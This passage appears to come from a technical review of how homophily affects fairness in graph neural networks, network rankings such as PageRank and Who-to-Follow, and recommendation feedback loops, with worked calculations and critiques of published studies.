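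The calculation leaves out the person's own data and assumes that contacts have nothing in common except their group. Ten colleagues from one office may have similar incomes, so averaging over them removes less variation than averaging over ten strangers, and the true multiplier would be smaller. But real models use many features, and small group differences in each can add up.

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated averaging as a low-pass filter. Differences between neighbours disappear quickly, while differences between large groups with few links between them fade slowly. If the sensitive attribute divides the network into such groups, group differences make up a growing share of the differences that remain.

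### The condition in FMP

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, proved a more general version of this result. *FMP* stands for fair message passing ("message passing" is another name for the exchange of data between neighbours). Their theorem allows groups of different sizes and includes the person's own data in the average. It gives a sufficient condition for averaging to increase bias:

(share of the group difference that remains)² × (number of people in the average) > 1

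If the number of people averaged differs between the groups, the smaller number applies. When the groups are equal and the person's own data is excluded, the left side is (2h − 1)² × d, the square of the multiplier above. With 10 contacts, including the person's own data raises the multiplier from 2.2 to 2.4 at h = 0.85 and from 0.63 to 0.90 at h = 0.6.

The 100-person example network does not meet the condition. Averaging over contacts leaves 26% of the group difference, equal to the network's assortativity, and minority members have only 5.75 contacts on average. Even with people's own data included, the left side of the condition is about 0.9. Jiang and colleagues present their theorem as correcting the common belief that homophily always makes graph neural networks more biased. The theorem predicts an increase in bias only when homophily is strong enough.

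They also conclude that bias grows with the size of the network, and their simulations show the same. But they hold the probability of a link fixed, so doubling the population doubles everyone's contacts. In the formula, bias depends on the number of contacts rather than the size of the network itself, and people on a real platform do not gain twice as many friends when its membership doubles.

The theorem defines bias as an upper limit on how much can be inferred about the sensitive attribute from the averaged data. A model that could infer the attribute may still not use it. In simulations by Loveland and colleagues, however, models produced gaps between groups even when the features encoded the attribute only weakly. The researchers varied the strength of this encoding from 1 (full) to 0 (none). In networks with strong homophily, lowering it to 0.25 left most of the gaps of graph convolutional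 networks and similar models unchanged or only a couple of percent smaller.

### When most links cross between groups

The multiplier depends on how far h is from one half, in either direction. If only 15% of a person's contacts are from their own group, averaging reverses the group difference but leaves it as easy to detect as at 85%. On a dating site where nearly all of a user's contacts are of the other gender, one could infer the user's gender quite reliably from the contacts' average height.

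Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) made this argument about labels in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, against the common view that graph neural networks need homophily to predict well. They considered two classes of people, with link probability p within a class and q between classes. Averaging makes a person easier to classify if the person has more than

(p + q)² ÷ (p − q)²

contacts. For equal classes, h is p ÷ (p + q), so this is the same threshold as in the derivation above, 1 ÷ (2h − 1)². The condition that lets a model learn the outcome from contacts therefore also lets it learn the group, with a different h for each.

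Ma and colleagues tested the idea on Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, in which 81% of links join papers on the same topic. They added links between topics according to a fixed pattern, so that papers on one topic gained links only to certain other topics. Accuracy fell at first and then recovered, reaching 86% when only 25% of links joined papers on the same topic, which was higher than on the original network. When they added the links at random, accuracy kept falling. A model benefits when members of the same class have similar neighbourhoods that differ from those of other classes, and homophily is one way for this to happen.

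*What Is Missing In Homophily?* (Zheng, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared measures of homophily with model performance on 31 datasets. Label homophily alone tracked performance much less closely than a combined measure that also covered how consistent neighbourhoods are within a class and how much neighbours' features depend on each other.

Reducing the share of same-group links therefore does not always make predictions fairer. In the equal-group example, reducing it from 85% to 50% would hide a person's group, but reducing it further to 15% would reveal the group again. Simulations by Loveland and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared designs that mix a person's own data into the contacts' average with designs that mostly keep the two separate. The separate designs were fairer almost everywhere, and their advantage was greatest where at least 80% or at most 20% of a person's contacts were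 from the same group. Group and label were unrelated in these simulations, so differences in the groups' true outcomes could not have caused the gaps in predictions between groups.

### People whose contacts are unusual

A network's average homophily can hide large differences in local homophily, the share of a person's contacts who have the same label as that person. A model trained mostly on people who share their contacts' labels learns to rely on contacts' data, and may then wrongly predict that a reliable borrower will default because their friends do. If such borrowers are more common in one group, the model will make this error more often for that group.

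Loveland and colleagues found signs of this in 2022. In their simulations, designs that mix a person's own data with their contacts' data did worst relative to other designs when most of the person's contacts shared their label but not their group, or their group but not their label. In those cases, the mixing designs' parity gap was 18% worse and their equal opportunity gap 35% worse. On Pokec-n, the mixing designs had a group parity gap of 6 points, compared with 1 point for the others. The designs' results began to differ among users who shared a field of work with fewer than 40% of their contacts.

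Loveland and Koutra (2024) studied the problem in more depth in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*. Their theorem considers a model trained on data where group and label coincide completely. It compares the scores of two new people with the same label but different groups. If their local homophily differs from the network's h by α, the gap between their scores, relative to the gap at α = 0, is

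(1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)) ÷ (1 + d(2h − 1))

The formula supports only the claim that the gap changes as people become less typical, not Loveland and Koutra's stronger conclusion that it grows. With h = 0.85 and 10 contacts, the gap between two people is one eighth of its usual size if their contacts are evenly split, and 1.4 times its usual size if all their contacts share their label. A gap also exists at α = 0, because the model learned from the training data to treat group as a sign of the label.

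Their experiments are better evidence. They trained seven models on two versions of each of three networks. In one version, the people used for training and testing had similar levels of local homophily. In the other, the training data mostly contained people with common levels, and the test data mostly contained people with rare ones.

| Network | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute | Same-label links | Distance between training and test levels | Average change in parity gap |
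|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | Whether a platform should ban a crowd worker | Language | 58% | 0.082 | +8.6 points |
| Pokec-Fair | Job, from five categories | Gender | 38% | 0.179 | +13.6 points |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | Student's major, from five | Gender | 39% | 0.037 | −3.4 points |

The average change was +6.3 points. The change was larger where the test people differed more from the training people, but three networks are too few to establish how the size of the change relates to that difference.

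Loveland and Koutra calculate these figures by subtracting the gap of a model that ignores the network. On Pokec-Fair, all seven graph models had gaps 15 to 76 points smaller than that model's when the test people were typical, and six still had smaller gaps when the test people were not. The increase of 13.6 points therefore mostly means that contacts' data reduced the gender gap by less than it did for typical people. The averaging formula suggests why contacts' data might reduce the gap. Users in this network have fewer than four contacts on average, so averaging would blur gender unless about three quarters of their ties were with their own gender. Loveland and Koutra do not report that share.

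They also rewired the three networks to separate the effects of overall homophily and distance. To make someone's neighbourhood more homophilous, they swapped a link to someone with a different label for a link to someone with the same label. They chose people who all needed a change in the same direction, and added links where swaps were not enough. They aimed for an average local homophily of about 23% in one set of networks and 77% in the other.

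In the homophilous set, testing on people with unusual contacts raised the parity gap by 8.8 points on average, and raised it in 17 of 21 combinations of model and network. In the heterophilous set, the gap fell by 5.4 points. These results support the concern about people with mixed contacts in an otherwise homophilous network. But the rewiring was based only on labels, so it may also have changed how strongly the networks were divided by group.

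### How much the network adds

Many papers cite Dai and Wang for the claim that graph neural networks make bias worse. Dai and Wang compared a graph convolutional network with an ordinary neural network that used only each person's own data. Jiang and colleagues later ran the same comparison, as did Qian, Mao and colleagues in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (2024). The table gives the group parity gap in points, first for the ordinary network and then for the graph network.

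| Network | Dai and Wang | Jiang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3.8 → 9.9 | 1.6 → 3.3 | 2.8 → 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 → 9.6 | 1.5 → 3.5 | 6.6 → 7.8 |
| NBA | 6.0 → 7.9 | 22.4 → 23.7 | 4.0 → 2.0 |

The gap grew in eight of the nine comparisons, but the size of the increase varied. Dai and Wang found increases of about 6 points on the Pokec samples, and the later studies found 1 to 2. The NBA results are especially uncertain because half of a 403-player network contains only about 50 members of the smaller group, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the gap by about 2 points.

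Differences in method could explain much of the disagreement. Training produces many versions of a model, and researchers must choose which to report. Qian and colleagues applied three published rules for this choice to the same method and dataset, and got parity gaps of 2.6, 8.2 and 5.6 points. The data may also differ, since Dai and Wang list 882,765 links for Pokec-z and Qian and colleagues list 617,958. Loveland and Koutra add that the published Pokec samples contain labels for only about 1% of users and that the rest cannot be recovered.

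Work from 2026 has not settled the size of the effect. *FairProp* (2026) repeats the claim that message passing amplifies bias, citing Dai and Wang among other evidence. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues cite some studies in which a network's structure increased bias and others in which it reduced bias, and call reconciling these findings an open problem. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* notes that the relationship between bias in a network's structure and the fairness of predictions has received little formal study.

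### Credit networks without relationships

Three other popular datasets contain no social ties. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) made them from tables of bank clients, defendants and credit card users. It linked two people if their records were similar enough, with thresholds of 80%, 60% and 70% of the maximum similarity, so two linked clients of the German bank may never have met. Even so, *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls all three "real-world network datasets".

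*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports high homophily by sensitive attribute in these networks and predicts that it will worsen bias. But the homophily can result from how the links were made. Defendants were linked by similarity in demographics as well as criminal records, so those from the same group were more likely to be linked.

These links also add little that the model does not already have, since they repeat information from the table. Qian and colleagues compared models with and without them:

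| Dataset | Accuracy without links | Accuracy with links | Parity gap without links | Parity gap with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 points | 36.7 points |
| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Credit default | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 points | 11.5 points |

*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) also found that a model that did not use links did well on the bail and credit default data, and gave the same explanation.

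The mix of links in the German data helps explain the large gap there. By Qian and colleagues' counts, about 80% of links join clients of the same gender, compared with 57% expected by chance. Only 59% join clients with the same credit rating, compared with 58% expected. Averaging over these links therefore adds information about gender but almost none about credit. This clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but it cannot show how biased a lender's model would be if it used real friendships. A low gap on this dataset also means little by itself, because a model that rated every client a good risk would be right 70% of the time and have no gap.

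Qian and colleagues built new datasets, including a network of 3,508 basketball and baseball players who follow each other on Twitter. The model predicts a player's sport, and the sensitive attribute is race. Adding the network raised accuracy from 67% to 95%, but it also raised the parity gap, the difference between the shares of white and Black players predicted to play baseball, from 30 to 81 points. However, 92% of the white players and 7% of the Black players in the data play baseball, so a perfect predictor would have a gap of about 86 points. The model without the network had a smaller gap because it was often wrong. The equal opportunity gap, which accounts for the sport each player actually plays, fell from 9.0 to 3.5 points with the network.

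This problem doesn't arise in one of their simulated networks, because both labels are about equally common in both groups and a perfect predictor would have almost no gap. Adding the network's links raised accuracy from 79% to 87% but made predictions clearly less fair, widening the parity gap from 1.8 to 11.0 points and the equal opportunity gap from 4.4 to 10.4.

Homophily by group may not be the only cause even in this case. Qian and colleagues gave some combinations of group and label more contacts than others. Among people with the negative label, members of one group have about 17 contacts on average and members of the other about 11. The model correctly classified 95% of these people in the better-connected group and 79% in the other. Without the network, the figures were 82% and 77%. An average over fewer contacts is less reliable, so the difference in the number of contacts probably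 explains part of the added gap.

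## How minorities lose or gain visibility in rankings and recommendations

A page of search results or suggested contacts shows only a few people, so a modest difference in average score between groups can leave one group almost absent.

### Measuring visibility

Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier (2022), in *Minorities in networks and algorithms*, describe visibility as the attention a group receives compared with what its prevalence or intrinsic value would suggest. They acknowledge that both baselines are debatable. Most studies use the group's share of the population:

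visibility = (group's share of the top k places) ÷ (group's share of the population)

In the 100-person example network, where the minority is 20% of the population, one minority member in the top ten gives a visibility of 0.5, two members give 1, and four give 2. The same ratio works for recommendations if the numerator is the group's share of all suggestions users see.

Suppose a platform ranks the people in the example by their number of links. Minority members hold 11.5% of all link-ends, a ratio of 0.58, but their share of the top ranks is much smaller. If links form at random within each kind of pair, reaching the top ten takes about 15 links, and the average minority member has fewer than six. About 98% of such networks would have no minority member in the top ten, and the top 50 would contain only about one.

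In *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025) prove a general version of this for large networks in which ties depend only on group membership. Unless the two groups have almost the same average number of ties, the better-connected group takes all the top places as the network grows. Real networks are less extreme because the number of ties varies much more within each group.

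A ratio below 1 is not always unfair. Shen and colleagues contrast the assumption that observed ties reflect people's real importance with the assumption that the groups are equally important, which makes any lasting departure from proportional shares a bias. They also show that incomplete records can produce a low ratio. If a dataset misses more cross-group ties than same-group ties, the minority will be under-represented at the top of the ranking even if it would not be in the complete network.

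### From ties to ranks

PageRank, which Google developed in the 1990s to rank web pages, also takes into account who a person's followers are. For person v, the score is

score of v = (1 − c) + c × (the sum, over v's followers, of the follower's score ÷ the number of accounts that follower follows)

The constant c is usually 0.85. A user whose only follower has a score of 2 and follows four accounts gets 0.15 + 0.85 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.58. A user with three followers, who each have a score of 0.5 and follow ten accounts, gets 0.28. Each person's score is proportional to how often a random walk visits them, if the walk follows a link with probability c at each step and otherwise jumps to someone chosen at random.

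If each tie in the example network represents two people following each other, and all members of a group are treated as alike, the minority receives 13% of the total PageRank, a visibility of 0.66. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) attributes much of a group's score in homophilous networks to walks that start within the group. In the example, only 20% of walks start at minority members, but these walks supply 44% of the minority's score. Few walks start within a small group, and homophily keeps most walks that start outside it from reaching it.

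The disadvantage can also grow towards the top of the ranking. In *Power-law hypothesis and (un)fairness of PageRank on undirected multi-type PAMs*, Borgs, Henning and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of undirected growth model described earlier and proved that the share of a group's members with a PageRank score above r falls as a power of r, and that the power can differ between groups. For a 20% minority and a homophily of 0.8, their formula gives powers of about −2.6 for the minority and −1.9 for the majority. At very high scores, each tenfold increase in r therefore divides the ratio of minority to majority members scoring above r by about five.

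A people recommender needs a separate ranking for each user. Personalised PageRank produces one using a random walk whose jumps always return to that user, which favours people nearby in the network. Twitter's Who-to-Follow algorithm uses similar walks to find a small "circle of trust" around the user, then ranks the accounts that people in the circle follow. If the circle's members mostly belong to the user's own group and mainly follow others in that group, most of the candidates will belong to it too.

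*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) compared five recommenders on artificial follower networks. All except Node2Vec tended to suggest accounts that already had many followers. Such recommenders disadvantage a group if few of its members have large followings.

### Different homophily in each group

In a follower network, one group can link mostly to its own members while the other does not. Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, built a growth model with a separate homophily setting for each group. The model starts with 2,000 people and adds links one at a time. Each person's activity score determines how likely they are to make the next link. As in the undirected growth model, the chance of choosing someone is proportional to their popularity times a homophily weight, but here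 popularity is the number of followers.

A majority member making a link gives weight h_MM to other majority members and 1 − h_MM to minority members. A minority member making a link gives weight h_mm to other minority members and 1 − h_mm to majority members.

Suppose a 20% minority currently receives exactly 20% of all links, and both groups make links at the same rate. The minority then receives the following share of new links:

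| | Minority prefers outsiders (h_mm = 0.2) | Minority neutral (0.5) | Minority prefers its own (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority prefers outsiders (h_MM = 0.2) | 41% | 44% | 50% |
| Majority neutral (0.5) | 17% | 20% | 26% |
| Majority prefers its own (0.8) | 6% | 9% | 15% |

The majority's preference matters more because majority members make 80% of the links. Preferential attachment then builds on these first steps.

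Espín-Noboa and colleagues simulated every combination of the two settings in steps of 0.1, with minorities of 10% to 50%, and ranked people by PageRank and by Who-to-Follow. For each ranking, they averaged the difference between the minority's share of the top places and its population share over all list lengths. They called the ranking fair if this average was within 5 percentage points of zero.

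When both groups were neutral, rankings were fair regardless of the minority's size. The minority was usually under-represented when the majority preferred its own members and over-represented when the majority preferred outsiders. For example, a 10% minority was under-represented on average when h_MM was at least 0.7 and at least as high as h_mm. If both groups were homophilous and unequal in size, a fair ranking required the minority to be more homophilous than the majority. With h_MM at 0.8, as in the table above, h_mm would have to be about 0.93 for the 20% minority to be ranked fairly.

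A minority that was under-represented in the top 5% of a ranking generally remained so until the list was extended to about 80% of the population. In these simulations, an employer who interviewed the top 50 candidates instead of the top ten would still see too few minority candidates.

Simulated networks with preferential attachment alone had no gap between groups, while those with homophily alone often did. This is good evidence that homophily causes the gap in the model, but weaker evidence about real rankings, because including homophily gave the best fit for only two of the four real networks studied. These were links between political blogs and links between Wikipedia pages about American politicians. In the Wikipedia network, women are 15% of the politicians, and their pages receive about 11% of the links.

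A model without homophily fitted a citation network of physics articles better, even though its two fields cited almost only themselves. The smaller field made 32% of the citations and received 32% of them. When both groups link almost only to themselves, each receives about as many links as it makes, so even very strong homophily need not put the smaller group at a disadvantage. A model with preferential attachment alone also gave the best fit for the fourth network, which was made up of retweets.

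### When a minority benefits from its own homophily

In the follower model, a minority always attracts more links if its members prefer to follow one another. Whom they follow does not affect who follows them, and each person's activity determines how many links they make, regardless of homophily. The group therefore gains links from its own members without losing any from the majority.

Mutual ties are different because each cross-group tie counts for both people. Shen and colleagues' theorem gives a condition for the case in which both groups link internally at a higher rate than across groups, and the cross-group rate stays fixed. In a large network, the minority takes the top places if

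(minority's share of the population) × (p₁ − q) > (majority's share) × (p₂ − q)

by more than a small margin. Here p₁ and p₂ are the link rates within the minority and the majority, and q is the rate between them. A 20% minority needs an excess over q more than four times as large as the majority's. In the 100-person network, each minority member would need more than seven ties within the group, instead of two, just to match the majority's average.

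Stronger homophily in a minority can harm that minority if ties within the group replace ties outside it. This happens in the homophily trap, which affects minorities below 25% of the population. Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier report a similar critical size for face-to-face contact, where time spent with one person cannot be spent with another. In the face-to-face model, too, the majority's behaviour explains most of the inequality, and the minority can reduce it only slightly.

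These results imply different advice for different platforms. Members of a small minority raise the group's visibility when they follow each other on a site where users follow accounts freely. The same preference for their own group could lower its visibility among people who have time for only a few close working relationships.

In *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (2020), Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues studied people recommenders using a model of two-group networks with preferential attachment, adjustable homophily and adjustable minority size. Espín-Noboa and colleagues credit them with showing that homophily affects minority visibility, but point out that the earlier model did not control for link density or differences in activity. Their own simulations suggest that density mainly affects inequality between individuals, while activity can also change the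 balance between groups. When only minority members became more active, the ranking shifted in the minority's favour.

### The algorithmic glass ceiling on Instagram

In 2018, Ana-Andreea Stoica, Augustin Chaintreau and colleagues studied asymmetric homophily using data on 550,000 Instagram users, which they collected before Instagram introduced suggested accounts. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018), an article from their university, reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women as with men.

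The researchers then computed whom two common algorithms would recommend. The Adamic-Adar method counts common contacts but gives less weight to those with many ties. The random-walk method takes two steps from the user to reach a friend of a friend.

| Accounts | Women's share | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 54% | 1.00 |
| At least 10 likes or comments | 48% | 0.89 |
| At least 10 recommendations, Adamic-Adar | 36% | 0.67 |
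| At least 10 recommendations, random walk | 30% | 0.56 |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, Adamic-Adar | 26% | 0.48 |
| Top 0.1% by recommendations, random walk | 28% | 0.52 |

Martineau's article describes some of these figures as the proportion of women who reach each level. They make more sense as women's share of the accounts at that level, because the figures for men and women at ten likes or comments add up to 100%.

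Women were the majority, so group size cannot explain their loss of visibility. Men, the smaller group, were more homophilous and gained visibility, as the follower model predicts. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that men's stronger preference remained after accounting for how much content people produced. Differences in the appeal of the content could still contribute. The recommendations were calculated from past data, so the table does not measure what happened once Instagram began suggesting accounts.

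Women's baseline share of the top users is also unclear. Martineau reports that women make up 54% of the 0.1% of users with the most engagement, the same share as in the whole sample, but The Morning Paper describes women as increasingly under-represented among users with more connections. The algorithms may therefore reduce women's share of the top 0.1% by less than the fall from 54% to 26% suggests.

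The researchers also proved that recommendations can amplify inequality in a model of a growing network. Newcomers always accept a link to their own group but accept a cross-group link only with a fixed probability. Without recommendations, the minority's share of links settles below its share of the population, and it settles even lower when some links come from recommendations, modeled as two-step random walks. The proof covers a minority in a network where both groups are equally homophilous, whereas the women on Instagram were a less homophilous majority. It therefore supports the general idea of amplification but does not establish what caused the Instagram figures.

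*Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* presents an earlier model in which a glass ceiling requires all three of preferential attachment, a minority and homophily. Espín-Noboa and colleagues found under-representation without preferential attachment, but they averaged over the whole ranking. A glass ceiling is a narrower condition, in which the group's disadvantage keeps growing at higher levels.

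### Inequality within a group

A group can have proportional visibility while most of its members remain invisible. If the same two minority members appeared in every top-ten list in the 100-person network, the minority's visibility would be 1, but the other 18 members would never appear.

Graph neural networks can contribute to this problem. By the theorem described earlier, a common type of graph neural network scores pairs within a well-separated group roughly in proportion to √(first person's ties × second person's ties). Subramonian and colleagues illustrate this with a small collaboration network where the groups are academic fields. In computer science, men average 3 ties within the field and women average 1.25. Since √3 ÷ √1.25 is about 1.5, the model would score a typical man about 50% higher than a typical woman when pairing each with the same potential collaborator.

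One measure of the gender gap in visibility within a field compares the average score the model gives to men paired with everyone in the field against the same average for women. Gender homophily can contribute to this gap because women in a mostly male field may have fewer ties, which leads the model to recommend them less. This can happen even if the model treats same-gender and cross-gender pairs alike, in which case the dyadic parity gap can be zero.

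On ten real networks, the predicted scores mostly matched those of trained models closely. The match was poorer when people had few ties or dissimilar data. The researchers used strongly homophilous groups, as the theorem requires. In three networks chosen to test fairness, scores ran from 0 to 1, and the average gap between subgroups was 0.013 for basketball players, 0.045 for the German credit data and 0.145 for a citation network. The links in the German data are not social ties.

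A version of the model that takes a plain average of contacts' data had smaller gaps, of 0, 0.015 and 0.090. In theory, its scores within a group should not depend on the number of ties, but in tests they still did to some extent. The plain average was also much less accurate for the basketball players, ranking a true link above a false one 58% of the time, compared with 75% for the common version.

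Inequality between individuals can arise without homophily. Espín-Noboa and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same score and close to 1 if a few people have nearly everything. For PageRank, the coefficient was about 0.5 in networks with preferential attachment alone, and between 0.7 and 0.9 when they added homophily. A correction that only restores the minority's share of the top places could leave most of this inequality in place.

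### Tests of newer recommenders

Recent tests of recommenders have focused more on text than on social ties. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three large language models as recommenders of Twitter posts. The 10,000 posts came from 1,000 people who had reported their age, race, gender and other characteristics in a survey. In each trial, a model selected 10 posts out of 100.

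Even when the models saw only the text, they selected posts by some groups more often than others. The share of posts written by people aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rest, while the share by those aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower. The share by Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. All three models favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of those by the youngest. Controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features reduced the typical difference between groups by about a third.

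This effect does not require homophily among users, since the models had no information about who knew whom. Homophily could still contribute when the models were also given likes, retweets and follower counts. This information generally widened the differences between groups and raised the average following of recommended authors from about 57,000 to 116,000, although a few very large accounts strongly affect these averages. If people mostly like posts by their own group, a larger group's posts will collect more likes, and a model that favours popular posts will pass on that advantage. Pagan and colleagues did not test how much of the popularity came from homophily.

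Language models can also recommend people directly. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to name experts in physics and compared the answers with publication records. The models reproduced the predominance of men, under-represented Asian scientists and favoured highly cited researchers. Citations may reflect homophily, but they may also reflect many other influences on a career. In a follow-up, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) found that whether groups appeared in proportion depended mainly on the context given in the request.

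None of these tests varies homophily while keeping the rest of the recommender the same. Simulations of social media feeds could, but *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026), which compares feed algorithms on three kinds of artificial network, leaves homophily to future work. So most of the direct evidence that homophily changes visibility still comes from tests of older algorithms, such as PageRank and Who-to-Follow, on artificial networks.

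## How recommended links change the network that models learn from

A platform's predictions can change the network they describe. Ferrara and colleagues present a cycle in which an algorithm uses the network to recommend ties, people accept some of them, and the accepted ties become part of the data for the next recommendations. A small bias in one round could therefore grow or fade over many rounds.

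### Two rounds of recommendations

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size and 1,000 ties, 60% of them same-group, and the platform recommends friends of friends. The earlier calculation for triadic closure gives 52% same-group suggestions (0.6² + 0.4²). How the network changes then depends on which suggestions people accept. The table assumes that people accept 500 suggestions per round and form no other ties, and that the platform updates its model after each round.

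| Acceptance of same-group suggestions, relative to cross-group ones | Same-group share after round 1 | After round 2 | Long run | Long run if the model never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 57.3% | 55.8% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 times as high | 60.6% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 61.9% |
| 3 times as high | 65.5% | 68.7% | 100% | 76.5% |

In the last row, the same-group share of new ties in round 1 is 3 × 0.52 ÷ (3 × 0.52 + 0.48), or 76%. This raises the same-group share of the whole network, so round 2 starts with more same-group suggestions. The groups eventually separate completely if the ratio is 2 or higher. Below that tipping point, the network settles at some mixture. Retraining increases segregation in the last two rows but reduces it in the first, where people accept both kinds of suggestion equally. The tipping point would be lower for a recommender that favoured same-group pairs more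 than this one.

### Separating initial tendencies from reinforcement

Someone who saw only the final network could not tell how much of its segregation came from the loop. Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, try to separate the two using the times at which people interact. They use a Hawkes process, a random process in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. For each pair of groups, the rate of interactions at a given moment is

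rate = μ + (the sum of α × e^(−β × time since the interaction) over all past interactions)

The baseline μ represents choice homophily, and the reinforcement α represents induced homophily, including any effect of the algorithm. The constant β sets how quickly the effect of an interaction fades. An interaction between two men could also stimulate interactions between men and women, but the experiments leave out such spillovers. Without them, each interaction triggers α ÷ β further ones of the same kind on average, and the long-run rate of interactions is μ ÷ (1 − α ÷ β).

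Perez and colleagues illustrate the model with a professional network, setting β to 1. Without spillovers, their numbers give these rates:

| Interactions | Baseline rate | Further interactions triggered by each one | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between men | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| Between women | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Between men and women | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Their measure of current bias is the within-group rate divided by the total rate. Here it is 87% from the baseline alone and 92% once reinforcement takes effect. The cumulative share of within-group interactions would respond more slowly to change. If 900 of the first 1,000 interactions were within groups and the next 250 were split evenly within and between groups, the cumulative share would still be 82%, although current bias had fallen to 50%. Neither measure corrects for group size.

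The long-run rates exist only if each interaction triggers fewer than one further interaction on average. Otherwise activity keeps growing and the bias may never settle. With spillovers, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of α ÷ β values is below 1. Networks close to this limit of one settle slowly, and a network with an average of 0.95 further interactions takes about eight times as long as one with 0.6. A stable network can still be highly segregated. A fairness measure that stimulates many cross-group interactions can bring a network closer to the limit, so researchers may have to wait longer before judging its effect.

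Leaving out spillovers can exaggerate long-run bias. The professional example reaches 92% without them, but its full version, in which within-group and cross-group interactions stimulate each other, gives 87.3%, barely above the baseline.

### The effect of retraining

The main simulation has 300 people in three groups. In the first phase, each person has an embedding that is unrelated to group membership, and active people see three candidates with similar embeddings. Whether a link forms depends on the two people's groups, the candidate's place in the list and the candidate's popularity. A link prediction model then learns from the resulting network and chooses the candidates from then on. In one version its embeddings stay fixed, and in the other it recomputes them midway. The table gives averages over 10 runs.

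| Model | Designed for fairness | Within-group bias, fixed | Within-group bias, retrained | Dyadic parity gap, fixed | Dyadic parity gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | No | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| CrossWalk | Yes | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| UGE | Yes | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Node2Vec | No | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DeBayes | Yes | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
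| FairDrop | Yes | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The figures 0.75 and 0.80 come from two versions of the simulation, not from one network at different times. The difference is fairly large compared with the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.02 to 0.03). Perez and colleagues conclude that regular updates amplify homophily when a model has no fairness constraint. That holds for the graph convolutional network, but Node2Vec has no such constraint either, and its results barely changed and were close to those of FairDrop and DeBayes. The type of model seems to matter at least as much as whether its designers aimed for fairness.

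The result for CrossWalk is less certain. The researchers also estimated α for each pair of groups in two shorter periods. CrossWalk's values were nearly uniform, between 0.37 and 0.46, which implies little extra reinforcement within groups. UGE's values were as concentrated within groups as those of the graph convolutional network. The bias figures suggest the reverse. Swapped labels would explain the mismatch, but the paper does not discuss it.

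The bias measure needs only a record of who interacted and when, whereas the parity gap requires the model's predictions. An outside auditor might therefore estimate the bias without access to the platform's model. In the simulation, ranking the models by either measure gave nearly the same order.

### German Twitter in an election year

Perez and colleagues also applied the measure to retweets about German politics in 2021, using a network of 70,384 accounts and 581,443 links. Within-group bias was high throughout and peaked in July, before the September election. The reinforcement of retweets between the two political camps dropped in the same period, which included the Rhineland floods. Perez and colleagues do not claim that the campaign or the floods caused these changes.

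The data show that the model can be fitted to a large real network and can detect changes over a few months. They are weak evidence of how segregated German Twitter was, because the researchers inferred the political camps from the retweets themselves. They used an algorithm to find communities of accounts that retweeted each other heavily, then labelled these left or right based on the accounts in them that used certain political keywords most. This method almost guaranteed that there would be few retweets between camps. The data also do not distinguish retweets prompted by Twitter's recommendations from other retweets, so they cannot show what the recommendations contributed.

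### Who gains over many rounds

In an earlier study, *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) used simulations to track a group's visibility over repeated recommendations. They started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, in two age groups. They rewired copies of the network to vary homophily and changed some users' group labels to vary group size. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three recommendations each and accepted one on average.

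A homophilous minority's share of recommendations grew over successive rounds of recommendation, while a heterophilous minority's fell slightly. The growth soon levelled off with one algorithm but was still continuing after 20 rounds with SALSA, the method behind Twitter's Who-to-Follow. The gains went to few people: in a network with a 10% homophilous minority, the best-connected 1% of that minority received more than 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds.

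Ferrara and colleagues simulated 30 rounds of recommendations on artificial networks of 1,000 people with a 30% minority. In each round, each person accepted one recommendation and dropped an old link at random. When both groups had a homophily weight of 0.8, Who-to-Follow and two similar algorithms strengthened links to the majority, and the minority lost visibility. When the minority's weight was 0.9 and the majority's 0.7, the same algorithms could increase links within the minority and raise its visibility. In both cases, Node2Vec slowly raised the share of links within the minority.

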